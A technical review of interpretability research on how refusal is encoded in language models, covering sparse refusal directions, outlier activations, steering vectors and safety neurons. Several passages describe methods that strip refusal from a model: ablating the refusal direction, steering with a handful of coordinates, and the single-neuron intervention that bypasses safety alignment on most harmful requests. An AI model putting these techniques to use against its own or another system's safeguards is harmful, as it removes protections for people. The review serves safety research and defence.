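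A fairer control would compare sets of coordinates that hold equal shares of the direction's squared length. In a random-looking direction, the largest eighth of the entries holds about half of the squared length, and so does a random half of the coordinates. If the large entries mattered beyond their size, steering with only the largest eighth would work better than steering with only the random half.

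For the other control, Siu and colleagues randomly rotated the refusal direction, but not the activations, and chose the same number of coordinates from the rotated version. The effect fell to between 1 and 11 per cent of the full version's, and they conclude that the sparsity depends on the model's own coordinates.

As described, the rotated condition steered with the rotated direction. In a space with thousands of coordinates, a random rotation leaves a vector almost perpendicular to its original direction. The typical cosine between the two is 1/√d, or about 0.02 for Gemma-2-2B. The control therefore removed a direction unrelated to refusal, and it would have failed even with every coordinate included, whether or not the original direction was sparse.

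The low rates in the two controls are also suspiciously similar. They are between 0.6 and 2.5 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4-mini, and between 11 and 15 per cent for Mistral-Small-3.2 and Qwen3-4B. These may just be the rates at which the unmodified models give harmful answers.

A proper control must rotate the activations, the weight matrices and the refusal direction together, so that the model's behaviour stays the same. Choosing coordinates in the rotated model would test whether the original coordinates are special.

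In rotated coordinates, the refusal direction looks random, so the largest 55 per cent of its entries hold 95 per cent of its squared length. That set closes 95 per cent of the gap, as the original set did, so steering with it should work about as well. Any advantage of the model's own coordinates would appear only as the one to four percentage points in the table above.

According to the paper's main formula, the sparse intervention used half of the coordinates to estimate how active the refusal direction was, then subtracted a multiple of the whole direction, which changed all of the coordinates. The result shows that half of the coordinates are enough for that estimate, but not that later layers use only that half.

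The paper's tests of general ability use a different formula, which takes every coordinate as input but changes only the chosen ones. On Phi-4-mini, removing the whole direction in every earlier block lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 22.4 points, while the sparse version lowered it by 2.0. This makes it unlikely that the sparse version suppresses refusal through general damage. But the sparse version also intervened on fewer blocks, so the choice of coordinates may have contributed little to the smaller drop.

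### Choosing coordinates by their effect

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha reached much smaller numbers in *What Drives Representation Steering* by selecting the coordinates that most affect a model's output. They worked with Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. For Gemma and Llama, they compared the difference of means with two trained vectors. They added a refusal vector to make the model refuse harmless prompts, and subtracted it to make the model comply with harmful ones.

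For each coordinate of the steering vector, researchers calculated the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change would shift the model's preference between the next word it produces with steering and the one it produces without. They zeroed the coordinates with gradients below a threshold, then compared this method with keeping the largest coordinates and with keeping random ones. Steering kept most of its effect until they had dropped about 85 per cent of the coordinates on Gemma, 96 per cent on Llama and 88 per cent on Qwen. When they kept the largest coordinates instead, they could drop about 80 per cent.

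The methods gave very different results for the difference-of-means vector on Llama. Steering with the full vector produced harmful answers to 87 per cent of prompts from StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, compared with 3.5 per cent for the unsteered model.

| Coordinates kept | Chosen by gradient | Largest entries | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.2% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 16.5% | 82% | 86% | 67% |
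| 3.8% | 83% | 76% | 28% |
| 0.7% | 81% | 26% | 38% |
| 0.3% (nine coordinates) | 83% | 11% | 13% |

The last two columns mostly agree once we convert the number of coordinates into a share of the vector's squared length. A random 16.5 per cent of the coordinates holds about 16.5 per cent of the squared length and gave a rate of 67 per cent. If the entries follow a bell curve, the largest 3.8 per cent hold about 23 per cent of the squared length, and they gave 76 per cent. A random 3.8 per cent gave 28 per cent, while the largest 0.7 per cent, with about 6 per cent of the squared length, gave 26 per cent. The random choices are noisy, since a random 0.7 per cent gave a higher rate than a random 3.8 per cent. Still, keeping the largest entries seems to help mainly because they hold more of the squared length.

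The gradient column does not fit this pattern. Nine coordinates chosen by gradient did nearly as well as the whole vector, while nine random ones had little effect. The model responds much more to some coordinates than to others, and the size of a vector's entry poorly predicts which ones.

The result with nine coordinates holds for only one vector in one model, though. On Llama, keeping 0.4 per cent of the coordinates gave 69 per cent with one trained vector, and keeping 0.6 per cent gave 52 per cent with the other. On Gemma, keeping between 0.4 and 1.5 per cent gave only 7 to 25 per cent.

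The nine coordinates can stop the model from refusing but can hardly make it refuse. Llama answered only 3 per cent of harmless prompts when the full vector was added. With the nine coordinates added instead, it answered 95.5 per cent, almost as many as without steering. This suggests that the nine coordinates don't contain the whole refusal signal.

Steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Llama's perplexity was 12.0 without steering, 15.8 with the full vector and 20.9 when only nine of its coordinates were kept. The increase from 15.8 to 20.9 is surprising, because deleting entries makes the added vector shorter. Perhaps the experimenters scaled the sparse vectors back up, in which case steering changed each of the nine coordinates far more than the full vector did. Or the other entries in the full vector may reduce the effect of the nine.

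Cheng and colleagues also found that the sets of coordinates retained by the three kinds of vector overlap far more than expected by chance. They suggest that the methods converge on a small shared subspace. But the selection depends on the gradient, which measures how the rest of the model responds to a coordinate, and all the vectors for a given model enter at the same layer. Even unrelated vectors might therefore retain many of the same coordinates if the model's output is generally sensitive to them.

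The strongest sign that a few coordinates carry much of the refusal direction comes from Qwen 3 8B. When Cheng and colleagues steered the model with only the largest 0.1 per cent of the entries in the difference-of-means vector, about four coordinates, it gave harmful answers to 44 per cent of the StrongReject prompts. The rate was 3.5 per cent with the same number of random coordinates and 2.2 per cent without steering. If the entries followed a bell curve, the largest 0.1 per cent would hold little more than 1 per cent of the vector's squared length, far too little for such an effect. So this vector probably has a few entries much larger than a bell curve would produce, like the eight outliers that Siu and colleagues found in the smaller Qwen3-4B.

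Even here, the four coordinates could not make the model refuse harmless prompts, and it still answered 97.5 per cent of them. A large change in a few coordinates can also affect the model indirectly, because normalization then rescales all the others.

### Why a few are enough and none are essential

The vectors still worked after about 40 per cent of their coordinates were deleted at random. This seems to suggest that refusal depends on many coordinates, but it is also compatible with nine being nearly enough.

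To a first approximation, each coordinate contributes its entry in the steering vector times its entry in the gradient, and the contributions add up. Suppose ten coordinates contribute 25, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, for a total of 100, and the model's behaviour changes once the sum reaches 40. The two largest are enough, since they add up to 45. Deleting four coordinates at random leaves 60 on average, and the sum falls below 40 in only 7 of the 210 possible choices. So on the same model, steering would work with only the largest coordinates, and it would usually still work after random deletions.

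The example also shows that a sufficient set may not be necessary. Without the two largest contributions, the other eight still add up to 55, which is enough to change the behaviour. Someone who tested only the two largest would find them sufficient and might conclude that the behaviour depends on them.

The results for Llama suggest that something similar happens in a real model. Steering with a random 16.5 per cent of the coordinates raised the rate of harmful answers from 3.5 to 67 per cent, although such a sample includes, on average, only one or two of the nine that the gradient method selected. Steering therefore does not need most of the nine. A direct test would remove those nine and keep the other 3,063. If steering then worked as before, the nine would be only one of many sufficient sets.

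Other steering work has also found small sets of coordinates that are enough to steer a model. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports experiments in attention heads, which have 128 coordinates each, and in feed-forward blocks, which have 4,096. Steering four helpful coordinates worked better than steering the whole block, and adding two harmful ones made the result worse. The researchers identified the helpful coordinates by steering individual ones and comparing the results. Small sets that steer well are therefore not unique to refusal, and researchers find them partly because they search for coordinates with large effects.

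### What the unsteered model relies on

A safety behaviour depends on a few coordinates only if the model uses those coordinates without steering. Successful steering does not establish this, because steering can produce the right behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a toy network that turns its input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. Normally, the output depends only on the third value. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

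For x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For x = 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. If we run the network on 1 but replace the component of the hidden values along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one for 5, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as changing the input to 5, but the change comes entirely through the second value, which the network never uses without the intervention. A steering vector can likewise move coordinates in ways that ordinary prompts never do.

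Selecting coordinates for their effect makes this problem worse. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared copying a model's whole activation from one input to another with copying only a part that an algorithm had learned to select. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the other way. If three parts contribute 60, 50 and −10, the whole has an effect of 100, but the first two together have an effect of 110. Their larger effect does not mean that they represent the concept more purely.

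Tanyel and Ayvaz found large differences of this kind. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one learned direction of the last activation before the output changed the answer about a movie review three times as much as copying the whole activation. The objective used to learn the direction rewarded larger effects. When they changed only that objective, to match the effect of copying the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

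Their experiments were not about refusal, but the same reasoning applies to coordinates chosen by gradient. The gradient identifies the coordinates where a change would have the most effect, whether or not those coordinates change much in the model's normal operation. A coordinate might have a high gradient and yet barely differ between harmful and harmless requests. It would then be useful for steering but carry little of the model's own refusal signal.

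Siu and colleagues removed the refusal direction. This comes closer to testing whether refusal depends on it, because it removes something the model produced itself. But their main formula changes every coordinate, so the result does not show which of the direction's coordinates refusal depends on.

The number of large entries in a working steering vector may not be a fixed property of the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if a direction has no effect on later layers, we can add any amount of it to a steering vector without changing the output. The new vector may have large entries in entirely different coordinates, so a sparse vector can become dense, or possibly the reverse.

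This argument is sound to the extent that models ignore some directions, but its experiments are less convincing. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, on two chat models. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length one barely changed the results, but such a vector may be too short to matter next to the steering vector. They also found that vectors from two extraction methods had similar effects, even for a pair that pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54. That could mean that very different vectors steer equally well, or that neither vector steered much.

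An experiment that measures what a model relies on should use values the model produces by itself. One could copy only the candidate coordinates from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one and see whether the model starts to refuse. Copying the whole activation would show how large the effect is when every coordinate is included. Copying other coordinates with the same share of the refusal direction's squared length would show whether the candidates have more effect than that share explains.

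Such a test would show whether the candidate coordinates are enough to cause a refusal. Setting them to their average values, as in the control for outlier dimensions, would show whether refusal also depends on them. If the model still refuses harmful requests, other coordinates must also carry the refusal signal, however well the candidates work for steering.

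## Whether those coordinates are the outlier dimensions

In some models, a few coordinates seem to make up a sizeable share of the refusal direction. These coordinates are probably not the outlier dimensions, at least at the token where researchers usually measure refusal. In three of the four models with published measurements, outlier dimensions dominate the activations at other tokens but not at this token, and the fourth model has almost no outliers. This evidence is indirect. No published study seems to have removed the outliers and checked whether the model still refuses.

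### How an outlier can vanish from the refusal direction or dominate it

An outlier cancels out of the refusal direction if it has the same average on harmful and harmless prompts. For example, a massive activation that averages 1,000 on both contributes 0 to the direction.

Suppose that the average on harmful prompts is 1,020, which is 2 per cent higher. The subtraction leaves 20 for the outlier coordinate. If the model has 4,096 coordinates and the others differ by about 0.5 each, the squares of their differences add up to about 1,024, while the outlier's square is 400. The outlier accounts for about 28 per cent of the refusal direction's squared length.

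Variation of this size is realistic. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the largest massive activation had a standard deviation across texts of 5.5 per cent of its mean in LLaMA2-7B and 1.1 per cent in LLaMA2-13B. With the LLaMA2-7B figure, the coordinate's averages over two sets of 256 prompts would typically differ by about 12 through chance alone, which would give it a large entry in the refusal direction even if it had nothing to do with refusal.

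Massive activations at the first token cannot distort the "refusal direction" if every prompt begins with the same chat-format token. The activations there depend only on that token, so they are identical for all prompts and cancel when the harmless average is subtracted from the harmful one. The risk is greater when researchers average over all the tokens in a prompt. LLaMA2-7B, for example, also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break. In a 20-token prompt, a value of 2,000 there would raise the average for that coordinate by 100. If 60 per cent of the harmful prompts and 50 per cent of the harmless ones contained a full stop, the averages would differ by about 10, and the largest entry in the refusal direction would reflect punctuation.

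A few unusual prompts can also distort a difference of means. If nine pairs of prompts give the difference (1, 0) and a tenth gives (0, 10), the average is (0.9, 1), which points more towards the odd pair than the other nine. Scaling each difference to length one before averaging gives (0.9, 0.1). In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), this scaling improved steering in Gemma 3 27B for 12 of 20 concepts and never worsened it by more than one point. The largest gain was for a concept where a few pairs had differences about ten times as long as the rest. Scaling does not help if the same outlier coordinate dominates every pair, because it multiplies every coordinate of a difference by the same factor.

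### Outliers at different tokens

The most detailed measurements come from two companion papers on refusal and moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, reports that coordinate 788 accounts for 32 per cent of the residual stream's variance in Llama-3.1-8B, and coordinate 458 for 59 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Raman and colleagues found the largest massive activations at the first token in these same coordinates, about −300 in Llama and −9,057 in Qwen. In OLMo-3-7B, no coordinate accounts for more than 1.4 per cent of the variance.

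These shares describe content positions, the tokens that carry the text of a request. Researchers usually extract the refusal direction at the decision position, just before the reply begins. To compare the two, Reblitz-Richardson used the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the activations vary along:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

The λ's are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along perpendicular, uncorrelated directions. If four independent coordinates each have a variance of 1, the ratio is 4² / 4 = 4. If one of them has a variance of 100 instead, the ratio is 103² / 10,003 ≈ 1.06, so the outlier makes the activations look almost one-dimensional.

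A low ratio can also come from correlated coordinates, without any outlier. If four coordinates each have a variance of 1 but always rise and fall together, all the variation lies along (½, ½, ½, ½). The eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the ratio is 1. We can distinguish the two cases by shuffling each coordinate's values separately among the prompts, which keeps every variance but destroys the correlations. Shuffling raises the ratio from 1 to 4 for the correlated coordinates but leaves it at 1.06 for the outlier.

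At the decision position, the participation ratio was between 9 and 15 in all four models. Shuffling raised it to over 100, so the low ratio comes from correlations between coordinates rather than from an outlier.

The shuffled ratios also limit how large an outlier could be. If one coordinate holds a share s of the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed 1/s². A shuffled ratio of 206 therefore means that no coordinate holds more than 1/√206, or 7 per cent. The last two columns below follow from Reblitz-Richardson's figures:

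| Model | Largest share at content positions | PR at the decision position | PR after shuffling | Upper limit for one coordinate at the decision position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 10.3 | 206 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 8.6 | 210 | 7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 14.7 | 223 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70% | 9.4 | 112 | 10% |

Reblitz-Richardson also reports that no coordinate accounted for more than 5 per cent of the variance at the decision position in chat-formatted prompts, although outliers dominate elsewhere in Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS.

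Some models may have outliers at the decision position. Chat formats often end with a line break, and some models have massive activations at line breaks. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them there in Mixtral-8x7B but not in its chat version. Anyone who studies a new model or chat format needs to check the exact token.

"Content position" is also too broad a label. If one coordinate has 59 per cent of the variance, the participation ratio can be at most 2.9, yet the same paper gives ratios of 33 to 42 for Qwen's content positions in another sample. The two sets of figures cannot describe the same raw activations. The samples may have included different tokens, or one of them may have been rescaled as described below.

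*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), by another team, reports a similar pattern. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000. In models with middle-layer activations this large, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in those layers. Llama-3-8B and an earlier OLMo model needed hundreds of directions to account for that much, and their largest activations were only 30 to 40. Llama-3.1-8B has values around 300 at its first token, so the paper's analysis probably excluded that token.

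### Whether the refusal direction uses the outliers

Although no coordinate dominates the variance at the decision position, the refusal direction could still overlap with the outlier dimensions. A coordinate with 5 per cent of the variance could hold much of the refusal direction, because the difference between harmful and harmless prompts may account for only a small part of the total.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the variance along the refusal direction with the variance along random directions drawn to match the activations' covariance. The variance along the refusal direction was in the lowest tenth for OLMo-3 and at all four positions that carry a refusal signal in GPT-OSS. A direction with a large entry in a high-variance coordinate would usually have high variance itself, so this is evidence against overlap with the outlier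 dimensions.

The result means little for OLMo-3, which has hardly any outliers, but it is more informative for GPT-OSS. If one coordinate held 70 per cent of the variance and the rest were spread evenly over independent coordinates, about nine in ten of the matched random directions would have more than 4 per cent of their squared length in the outlier. A refusal direction in the lowest tenth would therefore have less than 4 per cent. This estimate holds only if the comparison used activations that include the outlier. A more direct test would check whether the largest entries of the refusal direction are in the known outlier coordinates.

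Refusal and outliers also seem to arise at different stages of training. Massive activations are already present before chat training and mostly keep their places and values afterwards. Reblitz-Richardson looked for an early form of refusal in OLMo-3 before chat training by computing the difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts. This difference had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the final refusal direction, and the variance along it was closer to the middle of the range, at the 37th percentile. Chat training therefore created a mostly new direction, along which activations normally vary little.

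The behavioural results also do not suggest that outliers make refusal fragile. When Reblitz-Richardson erased the refusal direction, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 57.5 per cent to 0 in OLMo-3, which has almost no outliers, and from 100 per cent to 0 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has the strongest outliers of the three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 90 to 47.5 per cent. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but OLMo-3 shows that refusal can depend on one direction in a model without dominant outlier dimensions.

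All these refusal measurements come from one research programme and four models. The comparison between Llama's content and decision positions was cross-checked only on OLMo-3, and the variance comparison covers only OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS. Reblitz-Richardson also notes that the methods paper describes only the measurement errors that were caught.

### How outliers distort comparisons between directions

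Outliers can make the directions for different concepts look alike, just as rogue dimensions make activation vectors look similar. In Qwen, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.90 between directions from two different sets of moral texts.

Outliers can also ruin the statistical test meant to catch such mistakes. To find out whether refusal draws on a model's moral concepts, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the refusal direction lies within a moral subspace, the space spanned by three directions that separate moral from neutral texts. A null test estimates how large this overlap would be for unrelated directions by sampling random directions with the same covariance as the activations and recording the overlap that only 5 per cent of them exceed.

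If one coordinate holds most of the variance, nearly all of these random directions point along it. If the moral directions also have large entries there, the random directions overlap with them almost completely. In Qwen, the threshold rose to 0.92 of a direction's length, compared with 0.36 in Llama and 0.26 in OLMo-3. At 0.92, the test can't distinguish even a direction with a strong real connection to the moral subspace from a random one.

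The usual remedy is to standardize each coordinate, dividing it by its standard deviation across a sample of activations. For example, the directions (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.90 because they share a large first coordinate. If the standard deviations are 30, 1 and 1, the directions become (0.1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1), and their cosine drops to 0.01. In the sample with the saturated tests, standardization raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama.

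At Llama's decision position, by contrast, standardization lowered the null threshold only slightly, from 0.148 to 0.114. This is further evidence that the outlier does not distort measurements there.

But the overlap test can fail at a decision position even without an outlier. In OLMo-3, activations at that position vary along only about 15 directions, so a random three-dimensional subspace would typically capture √(3/14.7) = 0.45 of a direction's length. When Reblitz-Richardson tested each moral direction against the other two, the overlap was between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null threshold of 0.557. Since the test did not identify even the moral directions as moral, it cannot show that refusal is unrelated to morality.

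Standardization has problems too, because its results can contradict those of another remedy, which removes every coordinate that holds more than 5 per cent of the variance. In one test by Reblitz-Richardson, the refusal direction had an overlap of 0.20 after standardization, above the control directions' 0.10. When the coordinates were removed instead, its overlap was 0.21, below the controls' 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson advises measuring at a different position or in a different format when the two remedies lead to opposite conclusions, as they do here.

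Standardization is also a poor way to test whether refusal lies in the outlier dimensions, because it shrinks exactly those coordinates. If the refusal direction has an entry of 20 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 100, that entry becomes 0.2, while an entry of 0.5 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5 becomes 1. The outlier seems to dominate the refusal direction before standardization and to matter little afterwards.

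A coordinate's effect on the model depends on how strongly later blocks respond to it. Qiu and colleagues found a gain as low as 0.004 for the outlier in one model. Ignoring the rescaling that affects all coordinates equally, that gain would shrink an entry of 20 to 0.08 before the next block used it, while an ordinary entry of 0.5 with a gain of 1 would stay at 0.5. A coordinate can therefore dominate the measured refusal direction even if the model barely uses it.

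### Indirect effects on refusal

An outlier can change whether a model refuses, through normalization, without carrying any information about harm. Suppose a token has 4,096 coordinates, all of size 1 except for an outlier of 64. The root mean square is about √2, so a reading of 4 along the refusal direction in the residual stream becomes 2.8 after normalization. If the outlier doubles to 128, the root mean square rises to √5 and the normalized reading drops to 1.8. A model that refuses when the normalized reading is above 2 would stop refusing, even though the residual stream has not changed along the refusal direction.

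The other way is through attention. The decision position receives information about the request from earlier tokens, and attention on the sink leaves less for those tokens. Suppose that a head puts 90 per cent of its attention on the sink and 2 per cent on a word that makes the request harmful. If the sink disappears and the remaining weights grow in proportion, the word's share rises to 20 per cent. The head's contribution to refusal could then grow tenfold, but whatever it carries from other tokens would grow tenfold too. Removing an outlier could therefore make a model refuse more or less often.

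In LLaMA-2-7B, an outlier coordinate has an unusually strong influence on attention. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, looked for coordinates to which the attention weights respond exceptionally strongly. Coordinate 2533, one of the two with massive activations, stood out in the query weights of all 32 layers, the key weights of 12, and the value weights of only one. It therefore seems to affect mainly where heads attend, rather than what they pass on. Dewage and colleagues did not measure refusal.

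Some evidence connects attention sinks with safety more directly. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared how much attention each head gives the sink when a harmful request gets a harmful answer and when the same kind of request gets a refusal. They then fine-tuned models on data with a growing share of harmful examples. With one training method, the number of heads that gave the sink more attention for harmful answers than for refusals rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share rose from 0 to 50 per cent. When they added a penalty for this extra attention during fine-tuning, the models gave fewer harmful answers.

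The penalty experiment suggests that changing attention to the sink can affect safety, though training with the penalty may change other things too. It does not show that outlier dimensions are responsible, since models can form sinks without massive activations. Liu and colleagues report in one part of their paper that switching off the positive heads made the model less harmful, and in another that it made the model more harmful, so their experiment does not clarify the matter.

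### The missing experiment

Researchers have measured how removing massive activations affects perplexity and general knowledge, and how removing refusal directions affects refusal. There seems to be no published study that removes the outliers or holds them constant, measures refusal, and compares the result with the effect of other damage that reduces general ability by the same amount.

Such an experiment is feasible in the models with known outliers. Raman and colleagues suppressed the massive activations by intervening just before the last matrix of the feed-forward block. Setting the values there to zero raised perplexity from 6.94 to 7.15 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.52 to 6.64 in Qwen2.5-7B. An experimenter would first need to confirm that the massive activations had disappeared. If they had, a large drop in refusals would be hard to attribute to general damage. OLMo-3 could serve as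 a comparison, since it has almost no outliers.

The experiment could start from the control described earlier, which compares fixing an outlier at its average with removing it. It also needs a third condition, in which the experimenter disturbs ordinary coordinates until perplexity rises by as much as it did when the outlier was removed. These are the main patterns to look for:

| Outlier fixed at its average | Outlier removed | Ordinary coordinates disturbed | Likely explanation |
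|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals hold | Refusals hold | Refusals hold | Refusal does not need the outlier |
| Refusals hold | Refusals fall | Refusals fall equally | General damage |
| Refusals hold | Refusals fall | Refusals hold | Refusal needs the outlier's constant value |
| Refusals fall | Refusals fall | Refusals hold | Refusal depends on how the outlier varies |

The average must be the outlier's own average across prompts. Sun, Chen and colleagues used this average, and their models worked as before. Raman and colleagues instead used the average of all the values in the same array, which removes the outlier almost as thoroughly as setting it to zero does. When they did this just after the last feed-forward matrix, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose above 21,000.

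The experimenter should test the first token and the decision position separately, because the outliers differ between them. They should classify each reply as a refusal, a compliant answer or incoherent text, so that incoherent output is not mistaken for compliance. They should also test harmless requests, since rescaling might make the model refuse everything more often. About 200 harmful prompts per condition would usually be enough to detect a fall in the refusal rate from 90 to 80 per cent.

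If refusals did fall, two further runs could test whether the outlier affects them indirectly. The experimenter would change the outlier again in both, keeping the original normalization factors in the first run and the original attention weights in the second. If refusals returned in the first run, the outlier had affected them by rescaling other coordinates. If they returned in the second, it had changed where the model attends. If they returned in neither, the outlier might carry part of the refusal signal itself.

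## Neurons, further directions and other safety behaviours

A few neurons can control whether a model refuses, and they do so more effectively than single coordinates of the residual stream. This isn't evidence that refusal lies in the outlier dimensions, because a neuron can write to every coordinate at once. Researchers have studied other safety behaviours less, mostly by measuring directions.

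### Why neurons have a natural basis

A neuron in a feed-forward block computes two weighted sums of the block's input, applies the SiLU function to one, and multiplies the results. This product is the neuron's activation, and it scales a fixed output vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, while its residual stream has 4,096 coordinates.

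Rotating neurons, unlike rotating the residual stream, changes a model's behaviour, because SiLU acts on each neuron separately. For example, SiLU turns the inputs (10, −10) for two neurons into about (10, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (14.1, 0), which SiLU leaves almost unchanged, so rotating back gives about (10, −10) instead of (10, 0). A mixture of neurons therefore can't replace a single neuron, which can lead training to assign individual neurons their own roles. Researchers call this a privileged basis. In the residual stream, only side effects of training, such as Adam's rescaling, favour particular coordinates.

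Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the feed-forward blocks' outputs. Those outputs are added to the residual stream and share its coordinates, so the same computation can involve few neurons and many coordinates. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour.

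Verb agreement is much simpler than refusal, and many behaviours may not be this sparse. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for recurring groups of neurons without choosing the behaviours in advance. One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Predictions barely changed when the researchers kept only these six neurons and four general-purpose ones, out of 86,016 in the same layers. But groups of up to 128 neurons explained a single layer's contribution on only 10.3 per cent of new prompts. The prompts came mostly from educational websites, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, so the experiment provides little evidence about refusal.

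### Safety neurons

Researchers report between one and 20,000 safety neurons, largely because they use different interventions. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave safety training to three models with about 7 billion parameters and identified the 20,000 neurons in each whose activations changed most (2.9 to 5.7 per cent of the model's neurons). They then copied these neurons' activations from each safety-trained model into its earlier version as it ran. This restored over 90 per cent of the safety-trained model's performance and raised perplexity by at most 0.5. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect on performance.

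However, the safety training could change only how strongly feed-forward neurons fired, so its whole effect had to pass through neurons, whereas ordinary training also changes attention. Many of the neurons are not specific to safety, since about 15,000 also ranked highly after training for helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues copied those neurons' activations from the helpful model into the safe one, the safe model became more helpful and less safe.

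In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a smaller set to strengthen refusal. They selected about 2,500 neurons that respond more to harmful requests than to harmless ones, and little to general-knowledge questions. In Qwen2.5-7B these are 0.23 per cent of the total, counting each neuron's two readings as separate units. The defence holds these neurons at their average values on harmful requests, either all the time or only when a detector flags a request. MT-Bench, in the table below, tests general conversation.

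| Model | Defence | Successful attacks | MT-Bench score | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 33.1% | 6.60 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With detector | 0.5% | 6.48 | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Always on | 0.3% | 4.84 | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 24.1% | 7.40 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With detector | 2.0% | 7.36 | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Always on | 1.7% | 5.86 | 12.5% |

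The detector hides most of the loss in general ability. In the always-on version, which holds these neurons at their values for harmful prompts, Llama still answered more than two thirds of the harmless questions, so these neurons alone do not determine whether it refuses. Zhao and colleagues also note that almost every neuron's activation differs between harmful and harmless prompts. Information about harm is therefore widespread, even though a small set of neurons can trigger refusals.

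*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that changing one neuron suppressed refusal on about 92 per cent of harmful test requests, averaged over seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Erasing the refusal direction suppressed refusal about as often. The simplest version of the single-neuron intervention lowered MMLU scores by 8.8 points on average, and a gentler version lowered them by 0.6.

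Kazemi and colleagues also tried the same approach on single coordinates of the residual stream, which is the most direct comparison between the two kinds of unit. The best coordinate reached only 45 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 39 per cent in Qwen3-8B. Its values on harmful and harmless requests overlapped considerably, while the best neurons separated the two cleanly. They chose the coordinates by their estimated effect on refusal, not their size, so it is unclear whether any were outlier dimensions.

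These results don't mean that refusal normally depends on one neuron. The intervention pushed the neuron's activation well outside its usual range, which amounts to adding a large multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. In Qwen3-14B, intervening on any one of three neurons was enough. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) describes a more careful test for models that process images as well as text. The test sets each candidate neuron to its average activation on safe requests, compares the effect with that of 300 control neurons, and repeats the search to find backup neurons that take over.

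*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) measures how far each neuron's output points along the refusal direction. Suppose a neuron with an activation of 6 has the output vector (½, ½, ½, ½), which is also the refusal direction. It adds (3, 3, 3, 3) to the residual stream and raises the refusal reading by 6. Switching off the neuron removes all 6, but deleting one coordinate of its output removes only 1.5. Refusal can therefore be concentrated in neurons even if it is spread across coordinates.

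The neurons that produce massive activations have output vectors with very large entries in a few coordinates. No published study seems to have checked whether safety neurons' output vectors also have large entries in the outlier dimensions. This would be easy to check, since the vectors are columns of a stored weight matrix.

### How many refusal directions there are

Removing one direction ends most safety refusals in ordinary chat models, but other directions may still be involved. Suppose three directions each contribute 3 to a total, and the model refuses when the total is above 7. Removing any one of them leaves 6 and ends the refusal, so each could be mistaken for the only refusal direction.

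Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many directions that control refusal. They trained each direction to control refusal with little effect on other answers, instead of computing it by subtracting averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose mixtures also control refusal, as long as no direction has a negative weight. They call such a set of mixtures a concept cone.

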